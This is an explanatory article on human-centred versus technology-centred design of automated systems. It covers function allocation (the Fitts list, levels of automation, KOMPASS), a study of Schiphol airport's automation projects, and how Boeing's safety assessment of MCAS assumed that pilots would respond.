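# Human-centred and technology-centred design of autonomous and cyber-physical systems, and the user as a fallback

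## What separates human-centred from technology-centred design?

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and control physical equipment, such as a car that keeps its own lane, an airliner on autopilot or a production line that schedules itself. In technology-centred design, engineers automate whatever they can and work out afterwards what the people around the machine will do. In human-centred design, they establish the person's role, abilities and needs at the start and keep testing them as the design develops. The choice matters most in a situation the automation cannot handle, because someone then has to act and the designers may not have planned for that person.

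Official definitions of cyber-physical systems differ on whether people are part of the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) entry *cyber-physical systems CPS* covers only networks of "physical and computational components", and its examples include smart manufacturing and traffic management. NIST's glossary page, *cyber physical systems*, also includes a definition that counts human components as part of the system.

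The operator, or end user, is the person who runs, supervises or rides with the system, such as a driver, a pilot or a plant supervisor. A fallback is the person or system that must act when the automation fails or reaches its limits. It can be a backup computer, but very often it is the operator. Ergonomics, also known as human factors, is the discipline that studies how people interact with the other parts of a system, and the profession that applies this knowledge to design. According to *What is ergonomics?*, a page from FEES, the federation of European ergonomics societies, the International Ergonomics Association adopted its official definition of ergonomics in August 2000, with two aims, human well-being and overall system performance. These aims can conflict, and much of the disagreement about the term "human-centred" is about which comes first.

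### From doing the work to supervising it

A turner at a hand-operated lathe guides the cutting tool and judges by eye and touch how the metal responds. Cooley (1987) explains in *Human Centred Systems* that with a numerically controlled lathe, a programmer describes the tool's path in symbolic commands and the machine follows them. The operator of an automated assembly cell, a group of robots and machines that puts together several products, is further removed from the manual work and may make nothing by hand all day. The operator instead watches a screen, clears jams and restarts the cell after a stop.

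In a partially automated car, the system steers and controls speed. The driver has less physical work but must still watch the road throughout, notice when something is going wrong, and step in.

Aircraft autopilots date from the early 1930s, but Boy (2017), in *Human-centered design of complex systems*, places the real change in the late 1980s, when cockpits became highly automated. Pilots then had to know how to manage onboard computers as well as how to fly. Boy, who has long experience in aerospace, describes this as a shift from control to management. Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues, in *Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles*, describe a similar change in factories. In their account, human control was simple under mechanisation, became cognitive with computers, and has even become emotional with semi- or full automation.

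Moving people into a supervisory role does not simply lighten their work. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, observed that control-room operators in a refinery cope easily on a quiet night but can face an excessive workload as soon as things go wrong. More automation and centralisation tend to widen this difference in workload. They found the most extreme case in electricity generation, where operators mainly wait for emergencies.

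### Two design processes

*The Social Shaping of Technology and Work* (Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett, 1988) describes how computer-integrated manufacturing, in which computers link design, planning and machining, was usually developed. Engineers settled the technical side first, and nobody considered the wider human and organisational side until the system was being installed. The alternative is to consider both from the start. NASA's version, which Boy reproduces, begins with scenarios of how people will use the system and an analysis of their tasks. Designers then decide which tasks go to people and which to machines, a step called function allocation, before they build any prototype.

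Few real projects match either column of this table exactly, but the contrast runs roughly as follows.

| | Technology-centred | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|
| When do designers settle the operator's role? | After the technical design, from the tasks that remain | Before the first prototype, together with the machine's tasks |
| Who has a say? | Engineers and the client; operators meet the system at installation or in training | Operators or people like them, with engineers and ergonomists, from the requirements onwards |
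| What do designers test? | Whether the equipment runs and meets its specification | The same, and whether representative operators can do their part in realistic conditions |
| When is the work finished? | When the system passes its technical tests | When people use the system and it solves their problem; monitoring continues in service |

Martin and colleagues present a design scheme, drawn from a European project on a flexible assembly cell, that pairs technical steps with human ones. While engineers write the requirements, the team sets objectives for the people who will run the cell. Alongside the functional specification, it allocates functions between people and machines. The team then decides how much variety and responsibility each job will carry and how far the workers will supervise themselves. Next it works on the ergonomics of the hardware and software, and it carries out a human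 factors evaluation alongside the technical one. Martin and colleagues concede that in practice the steps loop back on one another.

Martin and colleagues set a more demanding standard for a finished system than a technical acceptance test. Their seven questions are whether the system runs, whether it is put together as planned, how observers react to it, whether it meets the requirements, whether it solves the problem, whether people use it, and whether the benefits sufficiently outweigh the costs. A team answers these questions in order but has to plan for them in reverse, because a team that never planned to check acceptance may be unable to do so before the system goes into use. Martin and colleagues warn that users end up dealing with the questions that designers skip.

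They give an example of a system that does well on the early questions and badly on the later ones. In the process industries, computers calculated the best settings for a plant and presented operators with corrections to all of them at once, such as raising one temperature from 435 to 439 degrees, increasing a flow by 0.7% and lowering a pressure by 0.8 bar. Operators thought about one limit at a time, and they had learned never to take that temperature past 435 degrees because carbon would build up. The output didn't explain how the other changes compensated for the higher temperature. Since the operators were still responsible for any upset, they tended to play safe and ignore the computer.

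Martin and colleagues also describe a refinery extension whose design began from the operators' work. The project was to double the number of processing plants. Because the plants all shared energy utilities, a local upset could spread quickly, and the operators would need to talk to one another. The designers chose 13-inch screens over the more fashionable 19-inch ones so that even two short operators could see each other across their consoles while seated. They also mapped which operators would interact most, and on that basis the utilities console went in the centre of the room. Members of the design team were outraged because they thought the technologically advanced conversion unit belonged there. Later experience supported the layout, as operators could deal with major upsets only by coordinating from the utilities console. The example covers one plant and comes from advocates of the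 method, but a ranking of the equipment by technical importance seems unlikely to have led to the same layout.

How early a team can ask such questions depends partly on what it builds first. For most of the 20th century, Boy argues, engineers built hardware first, and ergonomists could only test a nearly complete machine. By then, drastic changes were too expensive, so ergonomists could only improve the user interface. Teams now develop an entire aircraft on computers and can put pilots into a simulation of it from the beginning. Boy calls this reversal the "socio-technical inversion".

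Starting with software makes early testing possible but leaves a different set of operational questions until late. A simulated cockpit may closely resemble the real one and still mislead. Boy calls what remains to be validated "tangibility", which covers both whether people can physically handle the system and whether they can understand the information it gives. For a weather display on a tablet, his team had pilots judge several configurations, including whether the tablet should be fixed in the cockpit or held in the hand, and whether storms should appear as vertical cylinders or as realistic clouds. Even good simulation does not reveal some behaviour. In Boy's view, complacency emerges in operation and designers cannot predict it beforehand, which is a strong reason for the last item on NASA's list, monitoring how people and system perform together in flight.

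### The magic human

In *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the "Magic Human"*, Trentesaux and Millot (2016) use the term "magic human" for the operator that technology-centred design assumes. They discuss intelligent manufacturing systems, factories in which software makes many of the control decisions. They argue that designers of these systems deliberately ignore the operator as long as everything runs correctly, but suppose that the operator has "magic capabilities" to fix difficult situations. When such a situation comes, the operator lacks the information needed for a sound decision. In a diagram from UPHF, a university in northern France, the magic human must supply perfect observations, perfect decisions and perfect actions.

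A designer who gives the operator no part in normal running has little reason to build displays that explain what the controller is doing, and the operator has little chance to form a mental picture of the plant. So the hardest cases go to the person least prepared for them. Even a very good operator has to guess if they couldn't see what happened in the last ten minutes. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as the "ironies of automation".

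More instruments do not necessarily give operators more information they can use. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The official account attributed this mainly to human failure, but Martin and colleagues argue that the ship's instrumentation had become too complex for the people in charge to cope with under stress.

Trentesaux and Millot conclude that designers must define the operator's role early in the design process, and they propose a method of cooperation between person and machine. Their examples from manufacturing, energy and transport can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

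### Two meanings of "human-centred"

"Human-centred design" can mean rather different things. The more familiar meaning is that the system suits its users. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), standard 9241-210 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable. Usability is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. ISO confirmed this second edition in 2025, so it remains current.

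ISO sets out six principles. Designers should start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, involve users throughout, let users' evaluations drive the design, work in repeated cycles, consider the whole user experience, and include several disciplines in the team. The principles apply to websites and vending machines as much as to process control, and ISO states that the document does not address health or safety in detail. The definition also refers to a "specified" context of use, so a team could specify normal running, achieve excellent usability there, and never examine the emergency in which the operator becomes the fallback.

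The other meaning comes from manufacturing and is about the worth of the work itself. Mike Cooley, an Irish-born engineer and trade unionist who worked in London, and Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, were reacting against Taylorism, or "scientific management", in which managers do the thinking and give workers minute instructions. Cooley thought that computers were about to do to designers what Taylorism had done to craftsmen. He described a software package that reduced architects to arranging ready-made building elements on a screen. Architects at a professional meeting had also reported, anecdotally, that colleagues who used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work afterwards.

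Cooley's alternative for the lathe keeps the computer but changes how the worker uses it. The turner moves a joystick or turns a crank to "machine" the part on a display that shows the workpiece and the cutting tool. The computer takes the tool's path from those movements, so the turner programs the machine by doing the job, without needing a symbolic language. Rosenbrock saw the same choice in engineering design, between giving skilled designers better tools for using their skill and breaking their knowledge into a sequence of simple decisions that someone with less training can make. He chose the first, with software whose displays let a designer assess a control system's stability and speed of response and see how to improve it. The publisher's description of Rosenbrock's *Designing Human-centred Technology* (1989) gives the aim as tools that support skills rather than machines that replace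 them.

Rauner and colleagues, whose project belonged to this tradition, argued that human-centredness "is not 'user friendly' writ large". They judged a workplace by how much freedom workers had over their time, movement, contact with others, responsibility, the development of their abilities, and the pressures on them. A lathe whose operator only loads blanks and presses a button might score very well for usability but badly on nearly all of these criteria.

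Experts were divided too. In 1984 Tom Sheridan surveyed twenty specialists from two groups within the International Federation of Automatic Control, one concerned with human-machine systems and the other with the social effects of automation. Martin and colleagues report that the first group tended to see human variation as a nuisance, while the second saw it as an asset.

Rauner and colleagues, who belonged to the manufacturing tradition, acknowledged a weakness in it: human-centredness is a subjective concept that designers cannot easily turn into operational criteria. But the tradition's case for human-centred design rests on production as well as dignity. *Computerised manufacturing and empirical knowledge* (1988), a study of German machine building, found that a feel for machines and materials still mattered in work with computer-controlled equipment, and that the computers were likely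 to undermine it, mostly as an unintended effect. This is a practical problem for a system that relies on its operator in a crisis. The tradition also continues today. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026) argues in *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design* that current visions of the digital factory draw on the related principle of optimising technology and work together.

### The case for automating first

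The engineers' case rests on a contrast that Cooley himself drew between machines, which are fast, consistent and reliable, and people, who are slow, inconsistent and unreliable but highly creative. He also called the machine "totally non-creative". That claim is less convincing now, which strengthens the engineers' case, since the range of work that machines can do well keeps growing. Taking a person out of a repetitive precision task removes a source of error and often a tedious or dangerous job.

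Some tasks must be done faster than a person can act. An airbag has to inflate within hundredths of a second of a crash, and anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure many times a second.

Human-centred design also has drawbacks. Rauner and colleagues recommend involving users continuously over several years, but admit users have conflicting interests. They repeat Rosenbrock's list of difficulties: workers may lack the technical knowledge to contribute on equal terms, laboratory trials leave out pay and the real pressure of work, and people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Boy, writing from inside the field, argues that ergonomists who began from existing technology and practice forced continuity on designers and mostly prevented disruptive innovation. When highly automated cockpits appeared, one of their objections was that the new work broke with the old.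 Boy thinks the specialists of the time lacked the concepts to evaluate such a change.

These are good reasons to automate a particular task, but much weaker reasons to leave the operator's role until last. Airbag designers decided at the start that the driver would have no role in inflating the bag, even if a sensor failed. The difficulty lies with systems that are fast and consistent most of the time but need a person the rest of the time. Human error is a reason to examine the operator's role in these systems early, because whatever makes people slow and inconsistent in normal operation will still affect them in an emergency.

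## How is work divided between people and machines?

Technology-centred design follows the simplest rule for function allocation, left-over allocation, which gives people whatever tasks are not automated. According to Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, designers who take this approach see technology as the source of efficiency and safety, and people as unreliable parts that cause malfunctions. On this view, every task moved to the machine is an improvement, and designers do not need a theory of what people are good at.

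The problem is that the remaining tasks have nothing in common except that engineers couldn't automate them. A plant operator might end up clearing jams, typing in batch numbers and diagnosing faults that the control software couldn't handle. Nobody has checked whether one person can do all of this, or whether clearing jams keeps anyone ready for a difficult diagnosis. Designers therefore come to depend on the magic human. Grote and colleagues find much the same weakness in the rule of giving each task to whichever person or machine does it more cheaply. The rule leaves out costs that are hard to quantify, such as the loss of know-how.

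### The Fitts list and its critics

A more careful designer compares people and machines task by task. The best-known basis for this comparison is a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces its eleven statements. Six describe what people did better than the machines of the time: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. The other five describe the strengths of machines: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and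 doing many things at once.

Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious than many of their later readers. They wrote that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. They also advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual flying. These warnings are in the text around the list, so a designer who uses only the list will miss them.

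Grote and colleagues point out that comparing people and machines task by task can leave people with an impossible job, even when each comparison is correct. Suppose designers automate a process because people are too slow to control it. People must then supervise the process in real time, and they may well be too slow for that too.

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan made a more basic objection. He accepted that the facts in such lists were correct but denied that people and machines were comparable. Much as Cooley later did, he contrasted consistent machines with flexible people, and he concluded that a system needs both and gains little from making them compete. He also thought that the comparison would leave people with no place in the system, because a designer has to describe a person's work in a machine's terms to compare the two. Once that description is exact, an engineer can build something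 that does the work better.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox fails because the list includes human abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody could describe mechanically. This was a fair answer in 1951, but it is weaker now that machine learning performs a kind of induction, as they acknowledge. It also makes the human column depend on what engineers have not yet built, so in that respect the Fitts list moves closer to left-over allocation as machines improve.

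In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further than Jordan. They rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because automating a task changes the work around it and gives people new ones. They advised designers to ask how to make the automation a good team player instead of asking "who does what". But an engineer still has to decide whether, say, a valve closes by itself. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity don't answer such questions explicitly and are hard to prove wrong.

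De Winter and Dodou argue that the list has survived so much criticism because it works as a scientific theory. They judge it by six criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. In their view, it does well on all six because it captures the main regularity of automation, that machines take over the functions they perform better than people. More detailed models cover more variables, but many apply only to a narrow task or need complicated calculations, and researchers have often tested them only in laboratories.

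This explains well why people keep citing the list, but it doesn't show that designers should use it. De Winter and Dodou say that the list, as a theory, is meant to explain allocations designers have already made, not to guide new ones. If designers have mostly automated whatever machines do better, a theory based on that rule will fit their practice, including their mistakes. Yet de Winter and Dodou also cite a 1997 review in which practitioners named the list, or variants of it, as the allocation technique they used most.

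### A test with a robot arm

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested the list's logic on a physical task that a person and a robot did together. The task imitated blending, in which a worker grinds damage off a metal surface. Twenty-six participants held handlebars on a robot arm and pressed its tool against a covered screen, where black rectangles represented the damage. Forces below 5 newtons had no effect. Above that, the rate of removal rose linearly with force up to 40 newtons, which cleared a spot in two seconds. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, called overblending.

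Every participant worked under four allocations, with five trials of each in a balanced order. In one, the person did everything. In two others, the person and the robot split the task, one positioning the tool and the other supplying the force. In the last, the robot did both while the participant watched for errors the experimenters had planted and pressed a button to stop them. Mol and colleagues measured time and overblending, and used questionnaires to assess acceptance, workload and sense of involvement.

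| | Person does both | Person positions, robot presses | Robot positions, person presses | Robot does both, person supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time (seconds) | 110 | 113 | 109 | 91 |
| Median overblending (points) | 0 | 21 | 12,368 | 5,269 |
| Mean usefulness rating (−2 to 2) | 0.18 | 1.04 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| Median frustration (0 to 100) | 24 | 29 | 66 | 10 |
| Median sense of own autonomy (1 to 21) | 20.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

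Mol and colleagues had predicted from the Fitts list that people should position the tool and the robot should press. This split led to significantly less overblending and frustration than the reverse, and participants rated it as more useful and satisfying. They also preferred it to working alone, probably because it was less tiring. But neither way of sharing the task was faster or produced fewer errors than manual work.

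The fully automated condition is harder to interpret. It was the fastest, but Mol and colleagues had tuned the robot to work near the limit of what a person could physically achieve. They also say it had the least overblending, although its median overblending was higher than in manual work and the difference between the two was not significant. The planted errors further complicate that comparison. Participants rated supervising second overall for acceptance, even though it gave them very little sense of autonomy. The sessions were short, however, and Mol and colleagues caution that acceptance may fall over long periods of supervision.

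The result supports the Fitts list less directly than it seems to. A designer who compared only speed would have given both tasks to the robot. The difference in who led the work was larger. Participants lost far more autonomy when they gave up the positioning than when they gave up the force, presumably because whoever positions the tool decides where the work happens. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025) reports another experiment in which performance and experience did not improve together. Errors fell as the level of automation rose, but participants' sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, was highest at the two middle levels, higher even than under full manual control.

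### Stages and levels

In practice a machine can do part of a function, although the Fitts list assigns each function wholly to a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Moving up one level can change the operator's role considerably. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, so an operator who is distracted for a moment in effect agrees. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

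In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a division of each function into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The collision avoidance system on an airliner tracks nearby aircraft, works out which of them are a threat and selects a climb or descent, but in most cockpits the pilot still flies the manoeuvre. Automation is therefore high in the first three stages and low in the last. A system that displayed the traffic and left the pilot to choose would have a similar level at the first stage but a much lower one at the third, and the pilot would need a different understanding of the situation.

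Parasuraman and colleagues began from the observation that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. In their model, designers propose a level of automation for each stage and then ask how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next), complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong decision or action would be, and revise the levels if necessary. This improves on a list of strengths because effects on the operator become a reason for choosing one level over another. But the model doesn't calculate the right level, so two teams could agree that a high level of automated decision-making would erode skill and still disagree about whether the gain in speed was worth it.

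### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale from human control to full automation, because it implies that more of one means less of the other. He sees the same mistake in the standard levels of driving automation. He proposes treating human control and automation as separate dimensions, which gives four combinations. An airbag has high automation and low human control. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano have high control and low automation, and people want them that way. A mousetrap has little of either. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach.

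He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of the former is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in how to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so he favours safeguards such as automatic limits on a train's speed through curves.

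Shneiderman is a little unfair to the four-stage model when he says its underlying message is still full automation, since Parasuraman and colleagues ask how far designers should automate each function. But he is right that automation and human control can increase together. A more serious objection is that the control may be nominal. An operator may have a stop button, a screen and legal responsibility but be unable to follow what the machine is doing or act in time to change it.

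Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, argue that people who supervise autonomous AI in railways, electricity grids and air traffic control remain responsible for key decisions they may no longer be able to understand, influence or justify. They doubt that explanations from the AI are enough, because a supervisor who mostly accepts or rejects its outputs still has a passive role. Common descriptions of that role can hide the problem. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that "human in the loop" once referred to a person who formed part of an actual control circuit, but that describing someone as "in" or "on" the loop now tells the reader little about what that person knows or controls.

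Shneiderman could reply that a powerless supervisor has low control by definition, so the case belongs elsewhere on his chart. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) classifies high-speed trading algorithms this way because they can destabilise a market before any trader reacts. The reply is fair, but it means that a designer cannot place a new system on the chart until someone has established what the operator can see, understand and change in the time available. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts AI as a possible collaborator provided that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. That condition requires the same check, since authority that exists only in the job description would not meet it.

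### KOMPASS and complementary allocation

KOMPASS, a Swiss method that Grote and colleagues describe, turns the idea of complementarity into criteria that a design team can check. It comes from socio-technical design, which began with studies of British coal mines in the 1950s. New machinery had led the mines to replace small, multi-skilled groups with larger groups of specialists. The small groups' pay had depended on the total output of three shifts, but the specialists were paid for their own tasks. When a disturbance in one task affected the next, the workers had neither the skills nor the incentive to fix it together, and productivity suffered.

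The criteria cover three levels. For the interaction between person and machine, the team asks whether operators can understand, predict and influence the automated process. This includes who has the authority to decide and whether operators can vary how closely they must follow the machine's pace and procedures. For the individual job, the team looks for a complete task with some planning, variety and opportunity to learn, since people who never use a skill are unlikely to have it in a crisis. For the whole work system, the team asks whether workers have the skills and authority to deal with disturbances where they start, before they spread.

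A KOMPASS project has four phases. The team organises the project, experts analyse the existing work, and the participants examine their own assumptions about people and technology before they derive requirements for the new system. Without the unusual third phase, an engineer who thinks of operators as a source of error and an operator who thinks of the software as a nuisance will argue about screens and buttons and not discover why they disagree. *Function allocation in complex systems* similarly argues for treating allocation as an explicit early stage with several groups of stakeholders, and adds that it should rest on evidence and use the language of risk.

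De Winter and Dodou's complaint about complementarity still partly applies to KOMPASS. Designers can use the method to show that a proposed allocation leaves the operator ignorant or powerless, but not necessarily to show which of two acceptable allocations is better. The method also takes time and depends on a view that not every client will share, that people are capable of self-determination and development.

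Dettling and colleagues, one of whom helped develop KOMPASS, have applied its criterion of process transparency to AI. They propose building autonomous systems from "primitives", small units whose purpose and workings a person can easily understand. The operator would choose strategies and direct the units. In railway control, a good primitive would be finding every train whose route crosses a blocked section in a given period. Choosing the best rerouting strategy would be a poor one because it combines many actions and trade-offs. They have not yet built or tested such a system.

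### One blocked machine, three allocations

*Designing human–system cooperation in industry 4.0 with cognitive work analysis* (Pacaux-Lemoine, Berdal and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated factory cell in which shuttles carry products along a conveyor between seven fixed robots. Each robot attracts shuttles with a digital signal whose pull depends on the robot's distance, its queue and whether it can perform the next operation. No central controller directs the shuttles. The cell reacts quickly to disturbances, but people cannot easily see why a particular traffic pattern has emerged.

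Five minutes into Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues' test, robot W3, which performs operations 2 and 5, breaks down. Without it, only W2 can do operation 2 and only W4 can do operation 5. W4 is also the only robot that can do operation 3, so all three types of product now depend on it. The first two columns below describe hypothetical designs for handling this fault, and the third describes one close to what the researchers built.

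| | Left-over | Fitts list | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's part | Everything the software can resolve | Detecting the stop, calculating queues, rerouting shuttles | Routine routing, and simulating changes that the operator proposes |
| Operator's part | The repair, and any deadlock among the shuttles | Diagnosing the fault and judging which products matter most | Setting priorities and adjusting the routing, before the fault as well as during it |
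| What the operator knows | W3 has stopped and shuttles are waiting | The fault data and the queues at the time of the alarm | Each robot's recent work, supplies and energy use, and the likely effect of a change |
| What the operator can do | Restart W3 or stop the cell | Change the order of products, but not the routing | Change the order, make a robot attract fewer shuttles, redirect one shuttle, and try a change in simulation first |

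Under left-over allocation, the operator may not learn that W4 is the real bottleneck until the queue has formed. In an earlier study, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues described this as the usual position in such factories, where people are unaware of the running processes but still have to intervene when a machine breaks down or the shuttles get stuck. The operator's task is more sensible under the Fitts list, which assigns diagnosis and judgement to people. But that judgement depends on how the shuttles will respond, and the list assigns the shuttles to the machine. With the complementary design, the operator could see the load building on W4 and hold back the products that need operation 5 twice. They could also check the effect on a digital twin, a fast simulation that starts from the cell's current state.

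The experiment gave this theory only modest support. Twenty-three students ran the cell for ten minutes, some with the digital twin and planning aids and some without. The two groups did not differ significantly in finished products or energy use, but the aids did seem to change how people planned. More than half of the students without them started with two products of each type, while those with them tried a wider range of mixes. Many participants said they were too busy steering individual shuttles and dividing their attention between four screens to make much use of the aids. They wanted the machines to handle more of the routine work so that they had time to plan. For instance, a robot that was low on parts could request its own delivery.

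## Why do designers leave unsolved problems to users?

Designers can come to depend on the operator without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a company is building a driverless vehicle to carry baggage across an airport, and an engineer points out that the sensors might treat the snowbanks left by ploughs along the roads as obstacles. Fixing this would take months, so the team writes in the specification that the vehicle operates on cleared roads and that snowbanks are out of scope. This is a reasonable way to finish a first version, but it doesn't settle who will deal with the snow.

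The test plan follows the specification, so the team tests the vehicle on cleared roads, and it passes. If the vehicle meets a snowbank during a trial, the attendant on board steers round it and the team records a completed journey. Later, the manual has to cover unexpected stops, so its writer adds that the operator must clear the route or move the vehicle by hand if it stops for an obstacle. The airport copies this instruction into its training material, and it becomes a duty of the ground staff. Nobody has asked how often the vehicle will stop in a snowstorm, or whether anyone will be free to deal with it. A worker who gets the procedure wrong is easy to blame because it is in writing.

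The example is invented, but snowbanks did stop a vehicle during a trial at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. A recent study of the airport's innovation department shows in detail how such decisions come about.

### Automation at Schiphol

*Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews of 45 to 75 minutes with nine members of the department. Three led the automation portfolio and six ran individual projects. Since 2020 Schiphol has been working to make its airside, the secured area where aircraft move and ground crews work, fully autonomous by 2050. It hopes this will ease shortages of staff and capacity. The projects include driverless buses and baggage vehicles, baggage-handling robots, and autonomous wheelchairs.

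The goal of full automation came first. The leads, often with outside consultants, reviewed existing processes and proposed one-to-one replacements. For each project, the department then looked for a supplier, favouring those that offered more autonomy, and ran a trial at the airport. Trials are its main performance measure. Staff use them to check whether the equipment can do the job and fits the airport's infrastructure and rules.

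Designers at Schiphol postponed the "concept of operation", which sets out which workers take part, what each of them does and who is responsible when something goes wrong. One participant defended this order, arguing that detailed work with many experts would be wasted if the technology turned out to be unsuitable. This is a serious argument there, because many projects ended after long trials. But others thought that operational questions came "too late in the game", and wanted the operations department to help while the concept could still change. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues found that by the time anyone considered the ground workers' practices, the designers had typically chosen the type of system, and meaningful redesign was rarely possible. The designers then relied on workers to make up for what the technology couldn't do.

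Participants also disagreed about whether a fallback was needed. Workers act as safety operators during trials, and the department expects to replace them with automation afterwards. But one participant described 26 employees who had learned to use the autonomous wheelchair and reset it after a malfunction. Another thought a fallback might be necessary only if the technology was not "proven enough".

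The second view depends on knowing when a system is proven, which the department had not settled. The driverless bus ran on one route for ten consecutive months, and some stakeholders still did not consider it safe enough. The trials also left out some of the difficulty of real operations, since the bus at first carried airport staff and no passengers, and the department often tested equipment in safe, isolated areas. Success in these trials is weak evidence that nobody will have to step in elsewhere.

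The study has only nine interviews, but they cover most of a department of around ten people. They can show that this order of work exists and how the people who follow it explain it, but not how common it is in other organisations or that earlier planning would have saved any of the projects. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues did not interview ground workers or suppliers. The lead researcher spends one or two days a week in the department, which may have made participants more guarded. The researchers also openly favour worker participation, and they analysed the interviews with a theory that treats design as continuing during use, which was always likely to clash with the approach of a department whose job is to validate technology.

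### Why the operator's part comes late

Cost and schedule pressures delay work on the operator's role even when everyone agrees that it matters. At Schiphol, other departments often asked project staff to add features to a trial, and the staff had learned to "protect the scope" because their budgets depended on it. Staff in that position can see a question about who will recover a stranded vehicle in January as another addition to the scope. The result may be the same as with left-over allocation, even if nobody on the team believes in that principle.

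Belief in eventual full automation makes the delay easier to justify. If operators will eventually no longer be needed, designing their job carefully seems wasteful. In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues described seven "deadly myths" of autonomous systems. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues draw on three of them: that autonomy is a single dimension (close to the single scale that Shneiderman rejects), that a machine can simply substitute for a person, and that full automation is always possible and desirable.

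Machines have taken over many tasks completely since then, so full automation sometimes works, but it is a mistake to plan as if it had already arrived. Schiphol's programme is due to last 30 years, and for much of that time people will have to cover for immature equipment. In principle the department could revise its goal along the way. One participant called the 2050 vision a "North Star" and said the work would show whether it was a good idea, but some of the people running the projects saw it as fixed.

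Buying from suppliers puts more distance between designers and users. The baggage robot at Schiphol was originally a product for food processing, and its makers had no particular reason to know how baggage handlers work. A supplier usually learns about the airport through a list of requirements and a trial period. The airport lacks the in-house expertise to change the product much afterwards, so it's often easier to change the work. Participants said the department now writes more open requirements and expects operations to adapt to what the market offers. This may be sensible where the old procedures are poor, and one participant called them "outdated and archaic". But staff then have to work around any mismatch between the product and their tasks that the supplier didn't notice.

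Designers also tend to start from incomplete descriptions of the work. "Move passengers from the terminal to the aircraft" accurately describes a bus driver's job but omits much of what a driver does, such as noticing that someone has boarded the wrong bus. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues distinguish work that follows consistent rules from work that needs social awareness and judgement of context. Rule-based work is easy to specify, but work that needs judgement is often missing from job descriptions, so designers may not know that they have removed it until someone has to put it back.

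Sarah Fox and colleagues (2023) call that repair work "patchwork", which they define as the human labour "in the space between what AI purports to do and what it actually accomplishes". It includes fitting a system into the workplace, troubleshooting and improvising. Patchwork helps explain why designers keep relying on users after a system goes into service. If workers quietly fix a fault every day, the output looks normal and the designers have little reason to change anything. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues suggest a shared log or a regular debriefing in which workers can report such mismatches.

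All of these causes let a project team avoid thinking about the operator. In safety-critical industries, however, engineers have to analyse failures formally, and they may write down that a person will respond in time and count that response as protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, the flight-control software that Shneiderman uses as an example of excessive automation. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved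 the stabiliser again five seconds later.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigations of the two fatal MAX accidents. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the risk that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. Boeing rated this hazard as "major", a class below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. The class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Under the current US rule, for instance, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single fault, while a major one need only be remote. Engineers can therefore design the machine to less strict requirements if they assume that pilots will handle its failures.

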